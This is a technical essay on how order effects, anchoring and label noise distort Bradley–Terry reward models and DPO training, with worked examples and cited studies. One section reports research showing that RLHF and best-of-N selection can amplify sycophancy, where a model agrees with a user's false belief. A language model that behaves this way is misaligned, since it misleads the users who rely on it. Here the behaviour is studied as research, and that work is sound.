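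### The closest available model

Another way to describe the fit is as the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities. To measure distance, statisticians use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a pair with true share p and fitted share q, it is

D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. With base-2 logarithms, its unit is the bit. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley–Terry training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average divergence over pairs, with each pair weighted in proportion to how often it appears in the data. Minimising the loss therefore minimises this average.

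In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) showed that when a researcher fits a model that cannot be true, the estimate still converges to a definite value as the data grow, but that value may not be the quantity the researcher wanted. White also showed that the standard significance tests are no longer valid in this case and derived more general ones.

The closest model can put two responses in the wrong order because the divergence measures errors in the shares and adds no extra penalty for predicting the wrong favourite. In the example, the best fit has an average divergence of 0.069 bits per comparison, compared with 0.071 bits for the best fit that gives a and b equal rewards. Putting b above a therefore lowers the average by only 0.002 bits, but training minimises that average, so it still returns this order.

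The order is clearly an error if *a* is the best response and annotators fail to notice how much better it is than *c*. Xing (2026) studies this possibility in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. In this theory, the log-odds of a choice are the true reward gap multiplied by a number for how well annotators can see the difference, plus any default preference. A near-even split can then mean that the responses are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to notice, as may happen when the other is fluent but contains a subtle factual error.

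Xing's main example is almost the same as the one above. Let the true rewards of a, b and c be 2, 1 and 0, with no default preference. The table uses one of the settings for which Xing reports a reversal.

| Comparison | True gap | Attention multiplier | Log-odds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| b over c | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| a over c | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

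Most annotators choose the better response in every pair, but the fit still ranks b first. If the multiplier were the same for every pair, the fitted rewards would be the true rewards times that multiplier, and a would rank first. The order reverses only because annotators find some differences much easier to see than others.

The misfit in real data may be much smaller. Xing analysed 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of 32 language models, after dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes. Xing split the log-odds into a part that one score per model could reproduce and a cyclic remainder, like the mismatch between a, b and c. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated data that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly (p = 0.008).

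This is fairly strong evidence that no set of scores generated the votes, but the best-fitting scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. A rough correction for random variation reduces this to 0.0013 bits, about a fiftieth of the loss in the example with a, b and c. The evidence was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

The votes combine many prompts and voters, so the remainder could come from that mixture rather than limited attention. They also compare whole language models, while a reward model scores single responses. Context effects that help one answer and hurt another can cancel when we average over prompts, so individual responses could fit the Bradley–Terry model less well than these figures suggest.

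A Bradley–Terry model can also fit perfectly when its rewards don't measure anyone's preferences. Developers sometimes create comparisons by taking the winner from a "good" source of responses and the loser from a "bad" one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that such data always follow the Bradley–Terry model if the two responses are drawn independently for each prompt. The fitted reward is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of the good source's probability of producing the response to the bad source's. A response that the good source produces twice as often as the bad source has a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69, whether or not people like it.

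### The reward depends on which pairs appear

If the model were true, sampling some pairs more often would only make the estimates of their reward gaps more precise. When the model is false, uneven sampling also changes the values that the fit approaches. Suppose the data contain k comparisons of a and b for every comparison of each other pair. Response a then wins 0.6k + 0.6 comparisons and b wins 0.4k + 0.9, which are equal when k = 1.5.

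| a–b comparisons for each a–c or b–c comparison | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.99 | 0 |

If a–b pairs appear more than 1.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, a gets the highest fitted reward, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The direct comparison between a and b, which a wins, has more weight in the fit, and b's large win over c has less.

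Comparing numbers of wins works here because a and b face each other equally often and face c equally often. If they face c different numbers of times, we need the win-matching equations. They show that a has the highest reward when

n_ab × (1/n_ac + 1/n_bc) > 3.

With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the left-hand side is 2, so b comes first. Halving the number of either b–c or a–c comparisons raises it to 3 and produces a tie. Halving the a–c comparisons raises a's reward relative to b's even though it removes some of a's wins, because a 60% share against such a weak opponent was lowering a's reward.

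Munos and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable. Their theorem covers pairs made by drawing two responses independently from the same distribution, such as a language model's output. If the best Bradley–Terry fit gets the share wrong for even one pair, some other distribution over the same responses produces different fitted rewards.

The proof uses the win-matching condition. If the predicted share for a response y against another response z is wrong, the condition requires y's errors against other opponents to cancel that error under the original distribution. Drawing z more often and the other responses less often gives the error against z more weight, so the errors no longer cancel and the rewards have to change.

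Their sampling scheme gives a simple rule for the example. Let a language model produce a, b and c with probabilities π_a, π_b and π_c. Against another response drawn from the same language model, counting identical responses as an even split, the expected shares are

a: 0.5π_a + 0.6π_b + 0.6π_c,
b: 0.4π_a + 0.5π_b + 0.9π_c.

The difference between them is 0.1 − 0.4π_c, so a has the higher reward exactly when c makes up less than a quarter of the responses. When the language model produces all three equally often, b ranks first.

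This can cause trouble during training. Response c has the lowest reward, so the language model learns to produce it less often. A reward model fitted earlier still ranks b first because b did so well against c, but b now competes mostly with a, to which it loses 60% of the time. If the developer refitted the reward model to new comparisons, a would rank first once c fell below 25%.

Another example from Munos and colleagues shows how much information a single reward can lose. Three equal-sized groups of people compare three responses, and each group has a firm preference about only one pair. Overall, people choose y2 over y1, y1 over y3, and y3 over y2, each two thirds of the time. If every pair is sampled equally often, each response wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same reward. The fit therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although the actual split is always two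 to one.

If the group that prefers y2 to y1 becomes slightly smaller, y1 gets a slightly higher reward than the others. A language model trained only to maximise reward would then always produce y1, even though most choices between y1 and y2 still favour y2. This example involves a mixture of tastes, but the reward model is fitted only to the combined shares, so a context effect that produced the same shares would lead to the same rewards.

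### Order effects after even randomisation

A common precaution against order effects is to randomise the display order, so that each response comes first half the time. If developers do not record the order, the reward model learns from the average over both orders. For a reward gap Δ and an order effect b, the averaged probability of choosing i over j is

p_avg = ½[σ(Δ + b) + σ(Δ − b)].

When display order is evenly balanced, a constant order effect of any size cannot change which response in a pair wins more often. At Δ = 0, the two terms averaged in p_avg add up to 1 because σ(b) + σ(−b) = 1, so p_avg is one half. Both terms rise with Δ, so p_avg is above one half exactly when i has the higher reward.

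The average does understate how strong the preference is. Cai and colleagues derive the exact relation:

p_avg − ½ = [σ(Δ) − ½] × (1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²),

where t = tanh(b/2) and u = tanh(Δ/2). The last factor is below 1 whenever b is not zero, so the averaged share is always closer to one half than the share without an order effect. For b = 2 and Δ = 1, the factor is 0.48, and a share of 73% falls to 61%.

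The next table converts the averaged shares back into log-odds, the scale the Bradley–Terry model uses. The sign of b makes no difference.

| True reward gap | Apparent gap, b = 0.5 | Apparent gap, b = 1 | Apparent gap, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 2.61 | 1.83 |

An order effect of 0.5 barely changes a true gap of 1, but an order effect of 2 more than halves it. Zhang and colleagues estimated the order effect b at −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on news summaries, which would make a true gap of 1 appear as 0.04.

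The apparent gaps also aren't additive. With b = 2, two true gaps of 1 each appear as 0.45, for a total of 0.90, but a direct comparison across the combined gap of 2 gives 1.05. Small gaps shrink by a larger proportion than large ones. Near zero, the apparent gap is the true gap divided by cosh²(b/2), or 0.42 times the true gap when b = 2. For very large gaps, the apparent gap is the true gap minus ln cosh b, which is 1.32 when b = 2.

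The relation between true and apparent gaps is therefore nonlinear, which breaks the chain rule just as the tanh length bonus did. Cai and colleagues use this to prove that, if the comparisons include all three pairs among some three responses, the averaged probabilities fit no Bradley–Terry model except for special sets of rewards, such as when all the rewards are equal.

Cai and colleagues add that the closest Bradley–Terry model may still be a very good approximation. We can check this with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, sampling every pair equally often and setting b = 2. The fitted rewards are 0.99, 0.50 and 0.

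| Comparison | Averaged share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| Best over middle | 61.1% | 62.2% |
| Middle over worst | 61.1% | 62.2% |
| Best over worst | 74.1% | 73.0% |

The fit misses each share by about one percentage point, an average loss of 0.0004 bits per comparison. Detecting this departure from the Bradley–Terry model at two standard errors would take about 2,400 comparisons of each pair. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the order effect is small. The fitted rewards have the right order and nearly the right proportions, but they are only half their true size.

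Halving every reward does not change which response scores highest, but it can affect training when developers penalize the language model for moving away from its starting point. In that case, halving the rewards has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and doubling the penalty.

A Bradley–Terry fit can rank responses incorrectly even when context effects leave the favourite in each pair unchanged. The ranking is preserved if all pairs appear equally often, or if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same language model, because a better response then has a better average result against the same opponents. The ranking can be wrong when two responses are connected only through different chains of comparisons.

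For example, let W, X, Y and Z have true rewards of 2.00, 2.10, 1.05 and 0, and again let b = 2. The data compare W with Z, X with Y, and Y with Z. These comparisons contain no loop, so the model fits them exactly. The fit shrinks W's lead over Z from 2.00 to 1.05. X's lead over Z is the sum of two gaps, X over Y and Y over Z, and the fit shrinks each from 1.05 to 0.48, for a total of 0.95. The fit therefore ranks W above X, although X is slightly better and would win most direct comparisons between them.

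### Why more data does not restore the true rewards

Theorems about reward models often state that the fitted rewards approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. Sun and colleagues, for example, prove that a neural network's reward gaps converge to the true gaps over most of the range of the text's features if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of those features, and training succeeds.

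With context effects, the first condition no longer holds. The network may still converge, but to the Bradley–Terry model that best fits the pairs in the dataset, as we would expect from White's work. We can no longer use the theorem to determine how far this model is from the true rewards, or even whether it ranks the responses correctly.

More data can make a Bradley–Terry fit more likely to produce a wrong ranking. In the example where a beats b 60% of the time, b beats c 90%, and a beats c 60%, the ranking is wrong if the fit puts b first when a is really the best response. With 100 independent comparisons of each pair, the fit gives b the highest reward in about 80% of datasets. With 1,000 of each, it does so in more than 99%, because random variation is less likely to hide the error in a larger dataset.

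More data helps when a context effect only weakens the signal. Xing calculates the minimum number of independent choices needed to tell which of two responses is better, given the size of the log-odds. To limit the chance of error to 5%, a test needs at least 4 choices if the log-odds are 1 in either direction, and at least 325 if they are 0.1. An unrecorded, evenly randomised order effect of 2 shrinks log-odds of 1 to 0.45, which raises the minimum from 4 to 17. Extra choices can make up for this loss when the goal is to find the better response, but they do not restore the measured log-odds to 1.

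Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, and they prove a second result under weaker assumptions. This result assumes that annotators choose the better response at least half the time, with a probability that depends only on the size of the reward gap and rises with it. Choices meet this condition if the order effect is constant and the order is evenly randomised. Xing's example does not meet it, because a is chosen over b 60% of the time and b over c 88% of the time, although both reward gaps are 1.

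Even for order effects, this second result requires the fitted model to agree with more than 85% of the annotators' choices. With b = 2 and a gap of 1, annotators pick the better response only 61% of the time, so no model can agree with more than 61% of their choices on such pairs. The result therefore doesn't apply to a dataset made up of close pairs like these.

A more flexible choice model does not solve the problem by itself. Xing proves that if each pair can have its own default preference, any rewards can explain any choice probabilities. The table gives two explanations of the shares in the first example. In each row, the reward gap plus the default preference equals the observed log-odds.

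| Comparison | Observed log-odds | Default if rewards are 2, 1, 0 | Default if rewards are 1, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.41 | −0.59 | +1.41 |
| b over c | 2.20 | +1.20 | +0.20 |
| a over c | 0.41 | −1.59 | −0.59 |

One explanation puts a first and the other puts b first, but both predict exactly the same choices. With more of these choices, researchers could estimate the first column more precisely, but they still couldn't tell which explanation is right. To decide, they need a justified restriction on the default preferences, an experiment that varies the context, or another kind of measurement.

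Response time is one possible measurement. Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known. A single choice provided 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The response time provided 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, and averaged 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps.

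Judging angles is much simpler than judging two long answers, where response time also depends on how much there is to read. Someone who misses a subtle error may also choose quickly, and that speed could be mistaken for a sign of a large gap between the answers. Annotation platforms typically record how long each decision takes, so developers could test whether these times help distinguish evenly matched answers from answers whose differences are hard to see.

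## When do context effects act as noise, and when do they bias the reward?

A context effect acts mainly as noise when the context favours neither response in a pair on average, and it biases the reward when the context tends to favour one kind of response. If the display order is random, a preference for the first slot helps each response half the time, which weakens the fitted preference but keeps its direction. If answers from one language model usually come first, the reward model can learn to score that model's style higher.

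### A test for each pair

Write c for a context, such as a display order or an earlier score. Response i's share of the choices against j is

observed share = the sum over c of P(c, given the pair) × P(i wins in context c).

The first factor is determined by whoever collects the data, and the second by the judge. To test for bias, we can check whether features of the two responses in a given pair, such as their length, style and author, help us predict which one the context will favour. If they do, the context effect can enter the fitted reward as a bias.

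We fix the pair because contexts can differ between pairs without favoring either answer within a pair. Suppose a developer sends coding questions to a judge with a large order effect and all other questions to a judge with a small one. The reward gaps between coding answers will shrink more, but neither answer in a pair has an advantage if both judges see the answers in random order.

| Context | Mainly noise | Bias |
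|---|---|---|
| Display order | Software picks the order at random | One model's answers usually come first |
| Reference answer | References resemble either response equally often | One model writes every reference in its own style |
| Earlier score | Either response is equally likely to carry one | Only revised drafts carry one, and it is always a failing score |
| Third response | It is equally likely to resemble either of the others | It usually comes from the same model as one of them |

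Randomizing the order still leaves a bias in the reward if coming first helps some responses more than others. Suppose a long and a short answer are equally good, but coming first adds 1.5 to the long answer's log-odds and only 0.5 to the short one's. The long answer wins 82% of the time in first place and 38% in second, or 60% on average. A judge with an order effect of 1 for both answers and a real preference of 0.5 for the long one would produce the same win rates, so we cannot distinguish the two explanations by swapping the order.

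### An uneven display

Suppose the worse of two responses has a reward gap of −0.5 against the better one, and the judge has an order effect of b = 1. The worse response's log-odds of winning are −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 when it comes first and −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 when it comes second. It therefore wins 62.2% of the time in first place and 18.2% in second. If it comes first in 75% of comparisons, its overall share is

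0.75 × 62.2% + 0.25 × 18.2% = 51.2%.

A Bradley–Terry fit that ignores display order gives the worse response the higher reward.

| Worse response comes first | Its share of wins | Fitted gap (true gap −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of the time | 18% | −1.50 |
| 50% | 40% | −0.40 |
| 75% | 51% | +0.05 |
| 100% | 62% | +0.50 |

The ranking of the two responses reverses once the worse one is shown first more than 72% of the time. For a closer pair, with a true gap of −0.1, the threshold is 54%. Close pairs, on which judges most often change their verdicts, are therefore the easiest to reverse.

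More data again makes the error more likely. If the worse response has a 51.2% chance of winning each comparison, it comes out ahead in nearly four out of five datasets of 1,000 comparisons and in more than 99% of datasets of 10,000.

A reward model usually trains on each pair only once, so context effects bias the reward through features that many pairs share. Suppose bulleted answers are no better than others but are shown first 75% of the time. With b = 1, they win 62% of their comparisons with unbulleted answers, and the reward model learns a bonus of 0.47 for bullets. A pointwise reward model then applies this bonus to every new response with bullets, even though it scores each response without a display order.

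### Where uneven contexts come from

A fixed slot can arise by accident. Public datasets such as HH-RLHF store a "chosen" and a "rejected" response for each prompt. If a developer has an LLM judge relabel these pairs without shuffling them, the response people chose always occupies the same slot. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), moving the human-chosen response from first to second place raised agreement between AI and human labels from 63.0% to 69.3%. If the chosen responses always came first, the judge's labels would therefore be biased against whatever people liked in them.

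Test sets can have the same fault. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the response order moved the accuracy of one judge, RRM-7B, by 46.2 percentage points on the PPE-IFEval benchmark. If the better response came first in half of the pairs, reversing every pair would barely change the accuracy of a judge with a constant preference for one slot. Assuming the judge favors the same slot on every pair, a change this large requires the better response to be in the same slot in at least 73% of them.

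Cai and colleagues tested uneven display, first with four simulated judges comparing ten items. When one item in each pair came first 75% of the time, fits without a term for order got worse. They then used verdicts from five real, order-sensitive judges, with 95% of the comparisons in one order. A pooled fit that ignored order became much worse at predicting people's choices, while fits with a term for order remained stable.

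The bias is harder to correct when the slot is completely fixed. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a model that adds three terms: the difference in quality, the judge's taste for elaborate answers, and an order effect. Adding 1 to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting 1 from the taste for elaboration leaves all predicted choices unchanged. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of the taste term fitted equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help.

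Xu, Zeng and colleagues could still estimate the order effect b because the same two answers appeared in both orders. But if model M's answers always come before model N's, b becomes part of M's reward.

Reference answers and earlier scores can create similar links. If one model writes all the references, favouring responses that match the reference also rewards that model's style. If only revised drafts come with earlier scores, a reward model trained on comparisons between revised and fresh drafts could learn to penalise any stylistic trace of revision.

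### Random label flips

Researchers usually study noisy preferences by flipping labels at random. If p is the true probability of choosing i and ε is the flip rate, the share of labels that favour i becomes

p_flipped = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

With p = 0.80 and ε = 0.20, the share is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the fitted reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives

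p_flipped − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

The factor 1 − 2ε is positive whenever fewer than half of the labels are flipped, so random flips pull a preference towards an even split without reversing it. Their main drawback is that training needs more data. The error bounds in *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) imply that reaching the same accuracy takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as it would without flips. This is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

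*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) distinguishes mislabelled pairs from uncertain ones, whose labels are close to random guesses. The two can have the same effect on choice shares. A random guess is wrong half the time, so replacing 40% of labels with random guesses is equivalent to flipping 20% of them. A judge that chooses by slot alone also produces random labels if the display order is random. In PRIMEAPE, the multilingual comparison of people and judges, the judges picked the same slot in both orders in 19% of decisions. With random order, this corresponds to flipping roughly 10% of the labels.

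### Losses that correct for flips

Two well-known corrections for direct preference optimization (DPO) use an estimate of the flip rate. Write L(w, l) for the ordinary loss when the label puts w above l, and L(l, w) for the loss with the opposite label. Then

conservative loss = (1 − ε)L(w, l) + εL(l, w),
robust loss = [(1 − ε)L(w, l) − εL(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε).

The conservative loss treats each label as probably, but not certainly, right. The robust loss subtracts the expected contribution of the wrong labels, so its average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. Chowdhury and colleagues, who proposed the robust loss, show that the same correction works for training a separate reward model.

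The next table applies both losses to the earlier example, in which 68% of the labels favour i after flips.

| Loss | Fitted share for i | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on clean labels | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Ordinary loss on flipped labels | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Conservative loss, ε = 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Robust loss, ε = 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.39 |

With plenty of data, the conservative loss shrinks the reward gap a second time, but it is more useful when data are scarce. If a pair has only one label, widening the gap always lowers the ordinary loss, whereas the conservative loss with ε = 0.2 is lowest at a gap of 1.39. The robust loss works less well when data are scarce, because it has no minimum on a single isolated pair and relies on similar pairs with conflicting labels to keep the rewards finite.

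Both losses assume that every label has the same known chance of being wrong, whatever the responses contain. In experiments, researchers know this rate because they flip the labels themselves. Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a task where GPT-2 wrote positive film reviews. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.99 with clean labels. With flipped labels, it was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for the conservative loss and 0.99 for the robust loss. With a separate reward model, however, the conservative loss helped, raising the final reward from 0.78 to 0.87, while the robust loss raised it to 0.94.

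Later tests have been less favourable to the robust loss. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) flipped 10% to 30% of the labels and measured how often each trained model beat one trained on clean labels. Ordinary DPO won 40.7% of comparisons on average, the robust loss 45.3% and the conservative loss 36.8%, even though both corrections used the true flip rate. In *CompassDPO* (2026), which flipped labels in a safety dataset, performance fell more slowly with both corrections as the flip rate rose, but it still dropped noticeably at higher rates.

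Neither correction can remove the error caused by the uneven display, because that error systematically favors the worse response. The worse response won 51.2% of those comparisons. With ε = 0.2, the robust loss raises this share to 52.1% and widens the worse response's false lead in reward from 0.05 to 0.08.

### Flip rates that vary between pairs

When the order is randomised evenly, its effect on any one pair is equivalent to random flips, but the flip rate ε depends on the reward gap. We can find ε by setting the share given by the flip formula equal to the average share over both orders.

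| True reward gap | Equivalent flip rate, b = 1 | Equivalent flip rate, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 29.0% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 26.0% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 10.0% |

The entry for a gap of 0 is a limit, since flips make no difference to a pair that already splits evenly.

No single flip rate fits every row. Suppose a developer sets ε to 10.7%, which is right for the closest pairs when b = 1. At a gap of 3, the better response wins 93.1% of the time, averaged over both orders. The robust loss converts this to a win rate of (0.931 − 0.107) / 0.786 = 105%. Since no reward gap can produce a win rate above 100%, training would push the gap up without limit.

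Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip rate for each pair of responses from their lengths, their predictability under the language model, and their rewards under the current model. For each of these, they use the average and the absolute difference across the two responses, neither of which changes if the responses are swapped. The flip rate therefore depends on the pair but not on which response won, which suits an order effect when the order is randomised.

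Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the flip estimates. A pair with an estimated flip rate of 50% has no influence on the language model, and a higher rate can reverse the pair's effect. This flexibility also means that we cannot determine the true preference from the shares of labels alone. In the uneven display, the worse response's 51.2% share could come from a true preference of 38% with 55% of labels flipped, or from a true preference of 51.2% with no flips.

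Xu, Ye and colleagues start by estimating flipped labels from what the language model learns early in training, reasoning that networks learn general patterns before they fit noisy examples. This approach is reasonable for scattered errors. But if one model's answers nearly always come first, the advantage this gives its style is also a general pattern, and correct labels that contradict it may look flipped.

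Detecting individual flips is difficult even when they are random. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* also tries to identify flipped labels, but at most half of the pairs it flags are actually flipped. It therefore gives suspicious pairs less weight instead of reversing their labels. Its models won 53% to 55% of comparisons with the model trained on clean labels.

### Reward models trained on corrupted labels

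Wu tested how label flips affect the reward model itself, training DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF. Wu flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels at random and tested the models on 8,552 pairs with unchanged labels.

Wu's main measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen response outscores the rejected one. In curves fitted to the results, the margin halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy fell slowly at first, by 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, but it was down 17.4 points at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

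The flip formula explains most of this pattern. Random flips shrink the gaps but keep their signs, and accuracy depends only on the signs. DeBERTa also became less confident, as we would expect from noise. Its share of high-confidence correct predictions fell from 39% to almost zero at 50% flips, while high-confidence errors did not increase.

Gemma fits the formula less well. With an exact Bradley–Terry fit, the margin should halve by the time 25% of labels are flipped, and sooner if most preferences are strong. Gemma's margin halves later, possibly because its single pass through the data did not reach the best fit or because of variation among only three training runs.

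Noise also made DeBERTa rely more on length. The correlation between its scores and response length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flips. With 50% flips, the rank correlation was 0.39, although the labels no longer contained any information about length. When labels contain little information, a network's own tendencies may have more influence on its scores, so even purely random noise can leave a reward model with a systematic preference.

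Wu then flipped a chosen 30% of the labels instead of a random 30%. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, but flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it for both reward models. DeBERTa's rankings differed from its clean version's on 23% of test pairs after the large-margin flips and 40% after the close-pair flips, compared with about 20% after random flips at the same rate.

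This result is surprising because flipping the clearest pairs would be expected to do more damage. Reversing a pair with a true share of 55% moves the share by 10 points, while reversing one with a true share of 95% moves it by 90. Wu suggests that close pairs provide most of the learning signal, but did not test this explanation separately. The finding comes from one dataset and needs replication before developers treat it as a general rule.

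Wu's experiment is also less relevant to ordinary order effects than it seems, even though they too change verdicts mostly on close pairs. Wu reversed every label in the closest group, a flip rate of 100%. When display order is random, a constant order effect is equivalent to a flip rate of at most 50% on any pair. Only an uneven context can consistently push the labels on close pairs in the wrong direction.

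Wu's random flips are a better guide to a randomised order effect. On the closest pairs, an order effect of 1.3 is equivalent to a flip rate of about 16%, the rate at which DeBERTa's margin halved. For Gemma, the order effect equivalent to the flip rate that halved its margin is 2.2. The equivalent flip rate is lower for clearer pairs, so a dataset that mixes close and clear pairs would need a larger order effect to reduce the margin as much.

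Wu also tested corrupted reward models in best-of-N selection, where a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and scored the selected responses with the clean reward model. Selection by the clean reward model improved this score by 0.335. The improvement shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50% flips.

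The corrupted reward models' own scores kept rising with N, as they would even if the scores were random, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A developer who watches only the training reward would therefore miss the failure. The clean reward model is also an imperfect judge, because it learned the biases of the same dataset.

### How optimisation enlarges a bias

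Training a language model against a reward can turn a slight bias in the labels into a strong bias in the model's responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies this effect for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. It uses the standard objective, which rewards high scores and penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. The optimal model multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

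If all responses of one type have the same reward, the odds between two types change by a factor of e^(β × reward gap). The table applies this formula to the uneven display, for a language model that initially produces the better and worse responses equally often.

| Source of the reward | Fitted gap | Share of worse response, β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | −0.50 | 38% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
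| Labels with random order | −0.40 | 40% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Worse response first 75% of the time | +0.05 | 51% | 62% | 92% |

Stronger optimisation makes up for the smaller gap when the order is random, but it makes the language model worse when the display is uneven. Best-of-N selection does even more harm with the uneven display, because it depends only on which reward is higher. If the worse type's reward is higher by 0.05 and the language model writes eight responses, best-of-N selects one of the worse type unless all eight are of the better type, which happens once in 256 prompts.

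Shapira and colleagues also connect the reward gap to the labels by averaging the log-odds of choosing the agreeing response over all pairs with one agreeing and one corrective response. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, this average is positive exactly when the agreeing responses have a higher average reward. Counting wins is not enough, because agreeing responses can be slightly preferred in most pairs and still have a lower average reward if the corrective responses are strongly preferred in a few.

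The result also holds for labels that violate the model if the bias is large enough. Suppose the true and fitted choice shares all lie between 10% and 90%, and the fit misses the true shares by one percentage point on average. An average bias of more than 0.11 in log-odds then guarantees a positive reward gap. However, the average reward gap determines the direction of change only under weak optimisation. As β grows, a few responses with extremely high rewards can dominate and reverse that direction.

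Shapira and colleagues measured how common such tilts are by adding a user's incorrect belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection made a language model more sycophantic on these prompts and less sycophantic on the others, even though the researchers had measured the tilt on a different model's responses.

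Sycophancy is a property of a response to its prompt, so a reward can represent a preference for it, and that preference is not a context effect. Optimisation works the same way for both because it uses only the fitted reward. However, the experiment doesn't show that biased labels caused the tilt, since the reward models were already trained and nobody controlled their training data.

### Policies trained on biased labels

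Experiments that train a language model on order-biased or anchored labels and then measure its behaviour are hard to find. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning* comes close, since it trains a language model with rewards from a judge that compares responses in randomised order to limit position bias. But its order test measures the judges' accuracy, not how a language model behaves after training with a fixed order.

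Other studies each cover part of the process. The experiments on robust losses train language models, but on randomly flipped labels. Cai and colleagues use uneven display order, but they measure fitted scores and rankings. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats AI labels as biased observations of human preferences and proposes a corrected version of DPO. It addresses the whole difference between AI and human preferences, not just the part due to display order.

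A direct experiment could use one order-sensitive judge and one set of response pairs, each containing answers of similar quality from models M and N. The judge would label the whole set twice, once with the answers in random order and once with M's answer first in 75% of pairs. Researchers would then train a reward model and a language model on each set of labels and measure how often the language model writes in M's style. With an order effect of 1, the uneven labels should give that style a reward bonus of 0.47. Starting from an even split between the two styles, ideal optimisation with β = 10 would raise M's share to 99%, so even a modest experiment should detect the difference. An anchoring version could keep the order random and attach low earlier scores only to M's answers.

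## How well do swapping, filtering and calibration correct order effects?

Randomising the display order stops an order effect from favouring one kind of response, but the effect still shrinks the reward gaps. Developers can reduce this shrinkage if they know which response came first, because a constant order effect adds b to a response's log-odds in one order and subtracts b in the other.

When two responses have a reward gap of 1, a judge with b = 2 picks the better one 95% of the time if it comes first and 27% if it comes second. The table shows the gap that a Bradley–Terry fit to this judge's verdicts would recover after each of the main corrections, given plenty of data. The filtering row assumes that the judge's two verdicts on a pair are independent.

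| Correction | True gap 1, b = 0 | True gap 1, b = 2 | True gap 3, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two probabilities | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.83 |
| Average the two log-odds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Keep only pairs with matching verdicts | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Record contradictory verdicts as a tie | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.83 |
| Fit b together with the rewards | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Every method ranks the better response of the pair higher. The methods differ in the scale of the rewards, the number of judgments they need and the kinds of order effect they can handle.

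### Averaging the two orders

Swap-averaging means asking for a judgment in both orders and averaging the results. Harrison Lee and colleagues averaged probabilities in their RLAIF study, which leaves the shrinkage shown in the first row of the table. Averaging log-odds removes it. In the example, the better response has log-odds of 3 in first place and −1 in second, which average to the true gap of 1. The developer can convert this average to a probability of 73% and train the reward model on that instead of on a single winner.

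Averaging over both orders works even if b differs from pair to pair, because each pair supplies its own two log-odds. However, coming first must help both responses in the pair equally. Otherwise, the average still favours the response that gains more from the first slot.

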